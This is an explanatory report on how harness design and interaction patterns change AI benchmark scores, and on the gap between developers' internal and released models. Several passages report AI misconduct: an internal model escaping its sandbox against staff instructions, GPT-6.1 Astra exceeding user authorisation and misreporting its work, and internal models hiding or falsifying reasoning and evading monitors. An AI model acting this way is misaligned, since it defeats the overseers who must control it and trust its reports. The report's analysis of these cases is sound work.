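Astra did well even under the Standard harness, partly because it took good notes. ARC Prize found that Astra had invented a compact notation for each game. One short line might record the turn number, the player's position and direction, and whether the player was carrying anything. Whatever context features OpenAI trained it with, Astra could evidently put much of what it needed into visible text.

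Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, which mixes a change of model with a change of harness. TNW made the same comparison in its launch coverage, but now treats Astra's 62.7 and Sol's 7.8 as the like-for-like figures. By that comparison, 54.9 points of the 92.1-point rise come from the new model and 37.2 from the harness. But the split depends on which change is counted first. Sol would probably also have scored higher with the Adapter, which would leave a smaller gain for the new model, but ARC Prize's results for Astra don't include a run of Sol with the Adapter.

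The 54.9-point figure also depends on the Standard harness having stayed the same between July and September. OpenAI's July description focuses on what the harness deleted and ARC Prize's September description on the notes it keeps, but both could describe the same software. ARC Prize mentions no revision to the harness in its Astra results, the notes to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* or the instructions in its *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*. Its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records a scoring change on 14 April, before both tests. That change made the median player the human baseline instead of the second best, and raised the cap on a level's score from 1.0 to 1.15 times the baseline.

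A revision therefore seems unlikely, though these documents don't rule it out. ARC Prize's practice doesn't always match them. The testing policy caps a run at $10,000, but all twelve Astra runs in the table cost more. The dated history of the code in ARC Prize's open repository would settle the question.

ARC Prize now intends to report scores from both harnesses and label them. Its *Results* lists 100.00 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November 2026 and 97.72 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Scores this high are hard to interpret without the label, because Astra's results show that a model can score 98 per cent in one harness and 17.5 per cent in another.

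### MiniMax: reasoning lost by accident

MiniMax had run into the same problem with its own customers soon after it launched its M2 model in late October 2025, when it found that many outside programs weren't sending the model's reasoning back to it between steps. MiniMax (2025) blamed a widely used interface, OpenAI's Chat Completions API, which doesn't support passing earlier reasoning back. OpenAI now steers developers away from that interface. According to The Decoder, people disagreed about whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an interface of this older type.

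The company's later technical report on the M2 series gives no figures for the effect, but its post of 3 November 2025 does:

| Benchmark | Reasoning kept | Reasoning discarded | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |
| Tau² | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |

Within one model, the effect ranges from 2.2 to 23 points, plausibly because some tasks store the state of the work outside the model. In SWE-bench, the model can reread the edited files and test results at the next step. In Tau², the model serves a simulated customer over a long conversation, and in BrowseComp it searches the web for obscure facts. In these two, a half-formed plan or a list of rejected guesses may exist only in the model's reasoning.

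MiniMax had a commercial reason to show that other people's software caused poor results, and it doesn't state how many runs each figure is based on. A 2.2-point difference could easily be noise, and although a 23-point difference is much harder to dismiss, it also comes from a single company's test of its own model.

### Anthropic: searching for tools instead of reading about all of them

According to Anthropic, the descriptions of more than 50 connected tools may take up about 72,000 tokens of Claude's context before it has read the request. With tool search, Claude starts with just one search tool of about 500 tokens and loads the three to five descriptions it needs. Anthropic tested this on jobs with large collections of tools connected through MCP, a common standard for linking models to outside services. Tool search raised Opus 4's score from 49 to 74 per cent and Opus 4.5's from 79.5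 to 88.1 per cent.

Anthropic doesn't state whether it had trained either model to search for tools. Tool search raised Opus 4's score by 25 points and Opus 4.5's by only 8.6, but Opus 4.5 had less room to improve. The difference is much smaller as a share of failures removed, at 49 per cent for Opus 4 and 42 per cent for Opus 4.5. If training on the new feature were behind the gains, one might expect the newer model to benefit more, but it didn't on either measure. The simplest explanation for both gains is that a model picks the right tool more easily from five descriptions than from fifty.

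Letting Claude write its tool calls as code had a smaller effect on accuracy. Scores rose from 25.6 to 28.5 per cent on Anthropic's own test of finding internal knowledge and from 46.5 to 51.2 per cent on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. Average token use on complex research tasks fell by 37 per cent. Without changing the way Claude works, Anthropic also added a few sample calls to each tool's description, and accuracy on tools with complicated inputs rose from 72 to 90 per cent. Anthropic ran all these tests internally and gives neither the number of tasks nor margins of error.

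### The claim of 99.95 per cent for Claude Opus 5

One of the largest reported gains from a change of harness comes from a vendor. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 99.95 per cent for Opus 5 in the company's open-source toolkit, against the official 30.16. Strands Agents calls its harness "minimal", but it provides a good deal that the official one doesn't:

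- a log file with the full history of the game, which the model can search;
- a command line and tools for reading and writing files;
- the ability to write Python programs, run them and check the results.

The harness calls the model again each time the queue of planned moves runs out. The model searches the log, may write a program to simulate the game, and saves its next moves to a file. In the code Strands Agents published, each call starts a new agent, so only the log and the files the model has written carry over from one call to the next.

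Strands Agents doesn't name the task set, but it mentions 734 scripts that the model wrote across 25 games. The public set has 25 games, so the score almost certainly comes from there. Anyone can study those games and adjust a harness to them. Strands Agents names no outside verifier, and ARC Prize doesn't verify community results by default. The official 30.16 per cent comes from the Semi-Private set, without code execution. The two scores therefore differ in games, tools and memory all at once.

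The result is still believable as a score on the public games. The design follows PRO-LONG, a research harness that ARC Prize tried with Astra, and in that test the model also built its own maze solvers and planners. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers could not run code. TNW reports that Nvidia also built a harness in which Opus 5 cleared every level.

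The claim is hard to interpret as evidence about the effect of training. Opus 5 apparently went from 30 per cent to nearly 100 without the retained reasoning and compaction that OpenAI credited for Sol's improvement. Anthropic may well have trained Opus 5 to use a command line and edit files, as the model does in coding work, but a searchable log and a programming language would help almost any capable model with these puzzles, however it was trained.

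### Tests in which the harness made little difference

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. It uses two general harnesses for most of its measurements, and readers have often suspected that these give shorter time horizons than the companies' own products would. To check this, a METR researcher ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex for *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026).

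METR's simpler general harness, ReAct, lets the model act, shows it the result and repeats. The other, Triframe, uses subagents to choose each action. One suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and further subagents rate the proposals. METR compared Claude Code with ReAct and Codex with Triframe, choosing the general harness that seemed to suit each model better.

Neither Claude Code nor Codex clearly beat the scaffold it was compared with. METR compared them using a bootstrap, which redraws the results at random many times and recalculates the time horizons each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 per cent of these samples. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5 per cent, which if anything favours Triframe, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

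The transcripts give some idea of why the products didn't do better. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, though there was no user to respond. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes followed its to-do list to the end even after the plan had turned out badly, and in one task it wasted most of its limited queries on a script that didn't print the answers. The companies built both products for people who check in on the work, while METR's tasks run unattended.

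METR's researcher says the versions of Claude Code and Codex that METR ran were "rough around the edges" and may have needed more tokens, although raising the budget for Opus 4.5 from 8 to 32 million tokens barely changed its result. Of the limitations the researcher lists, the most important here is that METR tested GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-Codex, which might use the Codex harness much better. The researcher doubts that GPT-5-Codex would more than double the time horizon, but an increase just short of doubling would still be large. METR had earlier tried GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI trained on compaction and partly for Codex, in the Codex harness, and saw no major improvement either.

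*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* supports the same conclusion. It compares several open harnesses, including Goose, OpenHands and OpenCode, with two models. For a given model, the share of tasks solved differed by at most 8 percentage points between harnesses, and only the largest of these differences was distinguishable from zero. The number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. A leaderboard that lists only success rates would not show this difference, which a buyer would notice at once.

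These results don't contradict ARC Prize's. ReAct shows the model its past actions and their results, and METR doesn't describe either of its harnesses as deleting reasoning. The tasks are also mostly software work, where files preserve the current state, and MiniMax found its smallest effect in software repair. A harness seems to matter most when it removes information that the model can't recover elsewhere. Weaker models may be more sensitive to the harness. In the Polar experiments, a very small model solved about a third of its problems in one coding harness and almost none in Codex.

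### More memory or a better fit with training?

OpenAI's two settings brought the test closer to the conditions of Sol's training, but they also let the model remember more. A person playing a puzzle game would also do better if they could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. MiniMax's *Aligning to What?* tells users of M2 that "its context is its memory", so changing what stays in the context also changes what the model can remember. These comparisons therefore can't isolate the effect of training.

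A two-by-two experiment could. It needs two versions of the same model, one trained with the pattern and one trained without it, and it tests both with the pattern on and off. The scores below are invented to show the calculation:

| Invented scores, per cent | Pattern off | Pattern on | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the pattern | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| Trained with the pattern | 20 | 60 | 40 |

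The pattern is worth 15 points even to a model that never trained with it, because any model benefits from a better memory. It is worth 40 points to the model that did. The part that depends on training is the difference between the two gains:

(60 − 20) − (30 − 15) = 25 points

It is a coincidence that Sol's score on the public games also rose by 25 points. That rise corresponds to the 40 in the bottom row, which is the whole gain of a model trained with the pattern. OpenAI's experiment has no top row, because it didn't include a model trained without the pattern. If that model had gone from 15 to 50 in the table, the bottom row would be the same, but training would account for only (60 − 20) − (50 − 15) = 5 points.

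The design works only if the two versions start from the same weights and train on the same tasks with the same amount of compute. Otherwise the better-trained model may gain more from the pattern simply because it is better. The subtraction is also less informative when scores are near the maximum. Astra scored between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent at every effort level under the Adapter, so a version better fitted to it could hardly have scored higher.

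In *OpenForgeRL*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) come close to this design, but with harnesses in place of a single pattern. Like Polar, their system trains a model through finished harnesses by intercepting model requests. They trained two versions of a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active at a time, and tested them on ClawEval, a benchmark of everyday jobs such as reading email or updating a helpdesk ticket. One version trained only in ZeroClaw, a lightweight harness. The other trained on the same tasks in ZeroClaw, the more complex OpenClaw, and Codex. Both versions first learned to imitate a stronger model and then trained with reinforcement learning.

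| Success rate, per cent | Tested in ZeroClaw | Tested in OpenClaw | Tested in Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.5 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| Trained in ZeroClaw only | 46.0 | 14.7 | 16.8 |
| Trained in all three | 48.5 | 20.9 | 32.5 |

Training in ZeroClaw alone helped a little in the other two harnesses, by 3.3 points in OpenClaw and 4.6 in Codex, so some of what the model learned carried over. Adding the other harnesses to the training raised the Codex score by a further 15.7 points and the ZeroClaw score by 2.5. The two-by-two calculation on these four scores gives:

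(32.5 − 16.8) − (48.5 − 46.0) = 13.2 points

The most likely explanation for this difference is practice with the harnesses themselves. Both versions had the same memory whenever they worked in the same harness, so a better memory can't explain it. They also trained on the same tasks, so practice on the tasks can't easily explain it. This is the clearest evidence in the published experiments that training in a harness raises scores in that harness in particular, though it comes from one fairly small model, and the table gives no margins of error.

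OpenClaw was the hardest harness to learn. With the full training, the model gained 9.5 points in OpenClaw, compared with 16.0 in ZeroClaw and 20.3 in Codex. Yu and colleagues note that OpenClaw uses far longer prompts than the others. They also had to describe the benchmark's tools in separate files for OpenClaw and Codex, because adding new tools to either is difficult, while in ZeroClaw they could add them directly. The low scores in OpenClaw and Codex may therefore be partly due to a poor fit with the benchmark, as well as to the harnesses' complexity.

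The experiments by Li and colleagues allow the same calculation for compaction. On SWE-bench Verified, their larger model scored 4.6 points higher with compaction than in one long window if it had trained with compaction, and 1.2 points lower if it had trained in one long window. The part that depends on training is 4.6 − (−1.2) = 5.8 points. The scores are so noisy that this is suggestive at best, and it comes from software repair, where losing history probably does the least harm.

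The corresponding figure for Sol could be larger or smaller. Measuring it would require training an otherwise identical model with its reasoning deleted after every step, then running both models through the same games. Only OpenAI has the weights and training environments to do that.

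## Why do internal and released models differ, and by how much?

Five things separate a developer's best system from the one outsiders can use: newer weights, interaction patterns the developer hasn't yet released, more computing per task, fewer safeguards, and restrictions on who may use what. The training that only OpenAI could isolate for Sol is just one part of this gap.

The simplest reason internal and released models differ is that the internal model has newer weights. Training ends before release, so for some weeks or months the developer has a model that nobody else can run.

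People with access to the same model weights may not be able to use the model in the same ways. The developer's engineers can use a new interaction pattern on the day they finish writing it, but everyone else must wait until it appears in a product or the API.

How much extra computing a model gets depends partly on money. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes gpt-5-thinking-pro, the ordinary thinking model set to use more computing on a question by working along several lines in parallel. ChatGPT customers could also use this setting. But in September 2026, OpenAI claimed that non-public tools had helped solve part of a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million reward. According to Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*, which cites the Guardian, the effort involved $15 million and 10,000 AI systems. Few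 customers would spend that much even if OpenAI sold them the same model.

Safeguards matter mainly for risky requests. Before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, OpenAI found that both had become easier to trick into harmful answers, so it changed which high-risk requests they refuse. The change affects questions about software vulnerabilities but hardly affects requests for a spreadsheet. Staff may also work under safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on internal deployment, and Mowshowitz's commentary on the card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), describes the internal controls as similar to those on outside use.

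Restricted access also means that some outside users get more capability than others. GPT-6 Astra can find and exploit unknown security flaws, but OpenAI gave the full version of this ability only to a small group of "alpha testers". Fortune (2026) reports that the group includes the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted-access programme for cybersecurity, and that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. A bank outside the group and a power company inside it could both truthfully say they use Astra, but only the power company would have the full ability.

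### Why the parts don't add up

Suppose that a model solves a hard mathematical problem in 10 per cent of its attempts, that newer weights raise this to 30 per cent, and that a program can check every answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For one attempt and for ten, this gives:

| Chance of solving the problem, per cent | One attempt | Ten attempts |
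|---|---|---|
| Released weights | 10 | 65 |
| Newer weights | 30 | 97 |

The newer weights alone add 20 points and the extra attempts alone add 55, but together they add 87, which is more than the sum of 75. With a hundred attempts, even the released weights would almost certainly succeed, and the newer ones would save money without raising the score. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that lacks the key idea may fail every time. Extra computing then adds very little until the weights improve, so adding up the separate gains is even less meaningful.

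The effect of an interaction pattern likewise depends on the weights it is used with. How much of Astra's ARC-AGI-3 gain was attributed to the model and how much to the harness depended on which change came first, and weights trained with a pattern usually benefit more from it. Safeguards reduce ability only on a few kinds of task. Access can't be measured as an amount of ability, because even a good feature is worth nothing to someone who can't use it. Any figure for the gap between internal and public models therefore has to be tied to a specific task, date, budget and outsider.

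### How the gap opens and closes

In the following invented example, a developer designs a new form of compaction, trains model B to use it, and later trains another model, C. The figures are scores on one test.

| Month | Event | Developer's staff | Users of the developer's app | Outside programmers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Engineers design the pattern; model A is on sale | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | Staff start using B | 60 | 40 | 40 |
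| 7 | The developer releases B, with the new compaction only in its own app | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| 8 | Staff start using C | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| 10 | The developer adds the new compaction to its API | 70 | 60 | 60 |

The gap opens in month 4, when B starts to do useful work inside the company. It doesn't open earlier, during design or training, because a half-trained checkpoint may be worse than the model on sale. In month 7 the gap closes for one month for people who use the app. Outside programmers can now use the same weights, but under different conditions, so they remain 10 points behind. C then widens the gap for all outsiders, and after the API release in month 10 they are all 10 points behind. If progress is steady, the gap keeps widening and narrowing but seldom reaches zero.

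If the developer paused training on C, staff would stay at 60 and the public would catch up with them. Cancelling the release of B would widen the gap, because the public would stay at 40 while staff moved ahead. OpenAI paused training and cancelled a release in 2026.

### Results from models that nobody outside could use

Outsiders can judge unreleased models best in mathematics, because a developer can publish a model's proofs without releasing the model. In July 2025, an OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Acharya and Delaney compare this model with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in early August. The Olympiad model was stronger at mathematics but would remain internal for months. They consider it typical of a growing set of systems "considerably ahead" of public ones.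 Their example establishes a lead in competition mathematics, but not necessarily in other areas.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) gives a fuller account of an unreleased model in use. About two months earlier, OpenAI announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. The company had designed this model to work alone for very long periods, and a few staff used it under monitoring.

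The model's persistence caused problems, as in one test where staff told it to post its results only to the company's Slack. It instead followed the instructions of the public benchmark it was working on, which said to submit results on GitHub, and spent an hour finding a hole in the sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet. Earlier models had given up at that point. OpenAI paused internal access, built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that watches a whole rollout instead of single actions. It also found that its models remembered instructions less well during long rollouts, and trained this one to remember them better. It then restored limited access, several weeks before the post appeared.

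During the pause, OpenAI's own staff couldn't use the model either, so it added nothing to what the company could do. Outsiders had already gained from it, since the training method it posted on GitHub appears in six later record submissions to the same benchmark, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7. OpenAI gives no name or release date for the model. Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model* notes that an unreleased OpenAI model also took part in the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

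In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, the one that TNW connects with the previous month's Millennium Prize claim. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* describes them as solutions to hundreds of open problems and partial progress on others, and adds that confirming them could take some time. A collection of this size is better evidence of the model's ability than one famous theorem, because a lucky choice of problem is less likely to explain it. But the number of problems the model tried and failed to solve and the cost of each success would matter just as much.

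### The Riemann hypothesis

Anthropic's strongest evidence is a result in number theory that an unreleased research version of Claude found and the company published in August 2026. It concerns the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the model raised a known lower bound from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. The model tried 650 ideas that failed, then directed about 60 subagents. The work took two sessions in Claude Code and 31 million output tokens. Two of Anthropic's own mathematicians studied the result, and a version written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, passed the standard validation tool. Anthropic didn't expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

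On 20 November, one of those two mathematicians, Levent Alpöge, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude over about six weeks. The hypothesis describes how the prime numbers are spread out, and mathematicians had tried to prove it since 1859. By his account, summarised in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's argument uses a calculus technique that fails for whole numbers, so Alpöge replaced that technique with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He writes that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end.

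The verification is strong for the original Riemann hypothesis. Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but a person or another tool must confirm that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis. On 21 November, the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain Lean and its main mathematical library, certified both the statement and the proof. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that two independent tools matched the theorem to the library's version of the hypothesis, and that separate programs then checked the proof, which runs to about 17 million lines.

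Alpöge also claims a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a much broader statement, but the certificate, as reported, covers only the classical one. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, noted that no human yet fully understands the argument. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, hasn't decided whether to award it. Its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

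The evidence about which model did the work is weaker than the evidence for the theorem. Alpöge's announcement didn't name a version of Claude. Later reports call it an internal or research version, without saying whether it is the one from August. A correct proof also doesn't show how much the unreleased weights contributed. Alpöge is an expert who chose a promising approach, and he had six weeks and presumably a lot of computing. To show that the released Claude couldn't have done it, someone would have to give it the same expert, time and computing, and nobody has reported trying.

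The August result allows a slightly better guess. Claude Code is a public product, so outsiders could use the same harness unless Anthropic's staff ran it with unreleased features. Outsiders could also have afforded the computing. OpenAI charges $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, and at that price 31 million tokens cost $1,240. Input tokens would probably add a good deal to this, and an unreleased Claude may cost more to run, but the total would still be far below $15 million. The most likely reason the result came from inside Anthropic is therefore its access to unreleased model weights, though its mathematicians may also have known better than most people what to ask for.

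### Astra, delayed, shelved and replaced

The GPT-6 series shows how the gap between internal and released models can grow or shrink without any change in what a developer knows how to build. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was pausing parts of its work on Astra but would eventually release the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) calls this possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing down a model specifically over cybersecurity concerns. On 1 September, OpenAI placed Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach it (*Path to Astra*, 2026). That level requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release, so it slows internal work too. OpenAI released Astra to selected organisations on 3 September, and paying ChatGPT users and API customers were to follow within days.

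Its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due out in October, but OpenAI announced on 28 September that it had shelved the model. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relays the reasons that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, gave the Wall Street Journal: the model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised, and it didn't always report accurately what it had done. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* adds that the model had improved on an earlier problem, "model laziness", and that OpenAI would keep its base for further reinforcement learning.

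A model that a company holds back is not necessarily much more capable than the ones it releases. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it was less trustworthy than GPT-6 Astra, and the reports from September include no scores that would show how much capability the public missed out on. The company may also have got little use from the model internally, since a coding agent that misreports its work wastes employees' time as well as customers'.

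GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November and may well have come out of that further training. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares it with GPT-6 Astra:

- 5.2 points higher on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work in many steps, at less than a third of the cost;
- 9 points higher on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work on the command line, also at less than a third of the cost;
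- 6.2 points higher on GDPval v2, OpenAI's internal test of long projects from real workplaces, with 22 per cent fewer output tokens.

The improvement in scores is modest, but the reduction in cost is large. Together they give a minimum estimate of the gap in the weeks before the release, when staff were already using GPT-6.2 Astra and the public had only GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also calls GPT-6.2 Astra the first model it has deployed "externally" that meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. That wording leaves open whether an internal model met the threshold earlier.

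Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares Astra's staged launch with Anthropic's decision earlier that year to limit the release of Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI had also introduced GPT-5.6 as a limited preview before releasing it more broadly. In these cases, some outsiders could use the new model while most, such as a hospital that wasn't among the chosen customers, could not. A single release date therefore doesn't capture the full lag between internal and public models.

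### What employees told Axios

The claim of a very large gap comes mostly from Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, an Axios report of 24 November. She writes that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models "far more powerful" than any they have released, and that both have struggled to make them safe enough for the public. Her sources are more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the internal debates. Some want to stop releasing the most advanced models and use them only inside the companies, while others want to stop training new ones. If the companies kept their most advanced models internal, there would be no planned release to close the gap.

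The report draws on more than two dozen sources, a lot for this kind of reporting, including employees with direct knowledge of what releasing the models would involve. But it gives no test score, model name or date to support "far more powerful". People who worry about a model are also more likely to talk to a reporter than people who find it a little better than the last one. And the sources may have taken part in the same discussions, so their accounts may not be independent.

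Some of what they describe has support elsewhere. They say that the most advanced internal models hide their reasoning or write misleading versions of it for the people who monitor them. OpenAI found something milder in a released model. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mills cites the Riemann proof, OpenAI's mathematics and the attack on Hugging Face as public signs of what unreleased models can do. These make it believable that unreleased models are ahead of released ones in mathematics and hacking. Neither she nor the companies offer comparable evidence for office work, writing or ordinary programming.

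The companies' replies don't settle how large the difference is. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. Exame (2026) notes that neither company has announced a general halt to releases. It also distinguishes the systems in the Axios report from GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, which OpenAI had released a week earlier. If that distinction is right, the claim isn't just about models that were about to come out anyway.

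### The case for a small gap

A company earns little from a model that nobody outside can buy, and a rival may release a better one in the meantime. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, a month after GPT-5.1 and shortly after Google released a strong new model. *OpenAI releases new upgraded version of its GPT-5 model amid intensifying competition* (2025), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua carried by SunStar, attributes the quick succession to competition. GPT-6 Astra came nearly two months after the general release of GPT-5.6, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed 75 days later. Many OpenAI employees use GPT-6.2 Sol, which anyone can buy, as their default model. This claim comes from an advertisement, but it suggests that staff don't do all their daily work on an unreleased model.

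Frequent releases don't prove that the lag is short, because a developer that releases a model every two months may have finished training each one six months before its release. Measuring the lag requires knowing when each model finished training, and developers seldom publish that date.

OpenAI finished GPT-4's initial training in August 2022 and released the model in March 2023, about seven months later. It kept working on the model in between. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before. He didn't say which of its two versions he meant. The lag before release was two to five months if he meant the June 2024 version, and six to nine if he meant the October one. He also didn't say whether he was counting from the end of initial training or the end of all training. The difference matters because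 developers do much of their reinforcement learning on tools between those two points.

For the models of 2026, public dates give only lower limits:

| Model | Known to exist inside | Status at a later date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 August 2026 | Limited release on 3 September | At least 24 days |
| OpenAI's long-horizon model | About 20 May 2026 | Limited internal use on 20 July | At least two months |
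| The model behind OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | 6 October 2026 | Unreleased on 24 November | At least seven weeks |

All of these are consistent with the lags of two to nine months for the earlier models. They can't show that lags have grown, because none of them is measured from the end of training.

Multiplying a lag in months by the speed of progress gives a rough gap in ability. On the three tests that OpenAI published, GPT-6.2 Astra gained between 5.2 and 9 points over GPT-6 Astra in 75 days. At that pace, a lag of two months corresponds to about 4 to 7 points and a lag of seven months to about 15 to 26. This estimate is crude because OpenAI chose the tests for an announcement, scores rise more slowly as they approach 100, and progress inside a company may be faster or come in jumps. Still, a gap of 5 points would be hard to notice in daily use, while one of 25 points would fit the employees'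 description fairly well, and which is closer to the truth can't be determined from published release dates.

The same multiplication shows how the gap could grow even if release habits stay the same. If AI systems make AI research twice as fast, a four-month lag will cover twice as much progress. Longer safety work before release would widen the gap further. A pause in training would narrow it, since internal models would stop improving while public models caught up.

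### How much comes from training on interaction patterns?

No public source separates the effect of training on new ways of using tools from the other causes of the gap. Accounts of unreleased models include a result and sometimes a token count, but very little about training. Mills names reinforcement learning as one of the techniques behind the rapid gains, but that covers much besides tool use, such as training on mathematical answers. OpenAI comes closest with its long-horizon model, which it designed for long independent work and then trained to remember instructions through long rollouts. It reports that the extra training kept the model aligned for longer, but it gives no figure and doesn't compare the model with one that lacked this training.

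A developer could partly explain the gap by running its internal and released weights on the same tasks, each with and without the unreleased pattern. This would show what outsiders would gain if the developer released the feature. It wouldn't show how much training on the pattern had contributed, because the internal weights already include that training and its effect would be counted as part of the gain from newer weights. Measuring that contribution requires a second model trained without the pattern, as in the two-by-two experiment. Training one at the scale of Astra would be very expensive, and a company that only wants to sell the better model has little reason to do it.

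## Should outside evaluators use a neutral harness or the lab's own?

An outside evaluator can't train a second model to measure what an interaction pattern contributed, but it can choose the harness for the finished model. It can test every company's model through the same simple interface, or run each model with the context features its developer built. ARC Prize and OpenAI defended opposite choices in 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result on ARC-AGI-3, and both have a good case.

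### The case for one minimal interface

ARC Prize built the benchmark to estimate how close AI systems are to general intelligence. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced it, defines general intelligence as the ability to solve problems that nobody designed or trained the system for. It compares a model taking the test to a person who walks into ARC Prize's testing centre for the first time, without a briefing or tools. People can solve the games under those conditions. If a model can solve them only inside software that engineers wrote for such games, its score partly measures the engineers' work.

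ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the whole public set. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent without a harness and 97.1 per cent with one. In another game, it scored 0 per cent with or without a harness. The model could evidently read the screen and send moves well enough to win, but the help that worked in the first game did not raise its score in the second.

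A shared interface also makes scores comparable. If Anthropic's and OpenAI's models each run in their own lab's harness, a ten-point difference could come from the weights or from the harness. ARC Prize therefore gives every model the same instructions and, by default, no tools. It tells each model that "your entire reply will be carried to the next turn", so any model can keep notes in its replies, as GPT-6 Astra did very effectively. ARC Prize expects a future general intelligence to need no more memory than that.

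Some evidence suggests that a single harness is good enough for ranking models. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) describes a study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. Changing the scaffold made scores hard to predict but left the models' ranking stable.

Starace's own experiment is less reassuring. It tested five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in three general scaffolds on the GAIA benchmark. After Starace excluded attempts affected by a software fault, the gap between the best and worst scaffold on the harder questions was 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 for GPT-5.5. Opus did worst in ReAct, a simple loop of the kind METR also uses. Using that loop for every model would have treated them identically but lowered Opus's score far more than GPT-5.5's. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but among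 the Claude models, Opus gained the most from the structured scaffolds on these questions.

The 28 points probably overstate the effect of the scaffold's structure, because the simple loop also had a web browser where the others had a search tool. Starace also ran every model with reasoning turned off, and half of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and difficulty are missing some attempts.

### The case for the developer's own settings

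OpenAI replies that a test always measures the settings, prompts and harness design along with the model. A generic harness is one such combination, and hardly anyone uses it for real work. Deleting the reasoning after every move handicaps Sol in a way that ChatGPT and Codex don't. Someone deciding whether to buy Sol, or whether to worry about it, will want to know what it does in the form people use.

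OpenAI's two settings are also general. Any developer can switch them on, and they work the same way whether the model is playing a game or fixing a program, so ARC Prize's evidence against specially built harnesses doesn't apply to them.

ARC Prize's own account of progress also makes its boundary hard to defend. It expects the best general ideas from harness research to move behind the API and eventually into the models. Its example is chain-of-thought, having a model write out its reasoning, which began as an outside technique and ended up in OpenAI's o1 model. ARC Prize already accepts that a model may use tools behind the API, where the tester can't see them. If OpenAI's servers kept the reasoning automatically, regardless of the tester's software, retained reasoning would presumably count as part of the model. It seems odd for a test's fairness to depend on which side of the API a company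 puts a feature.

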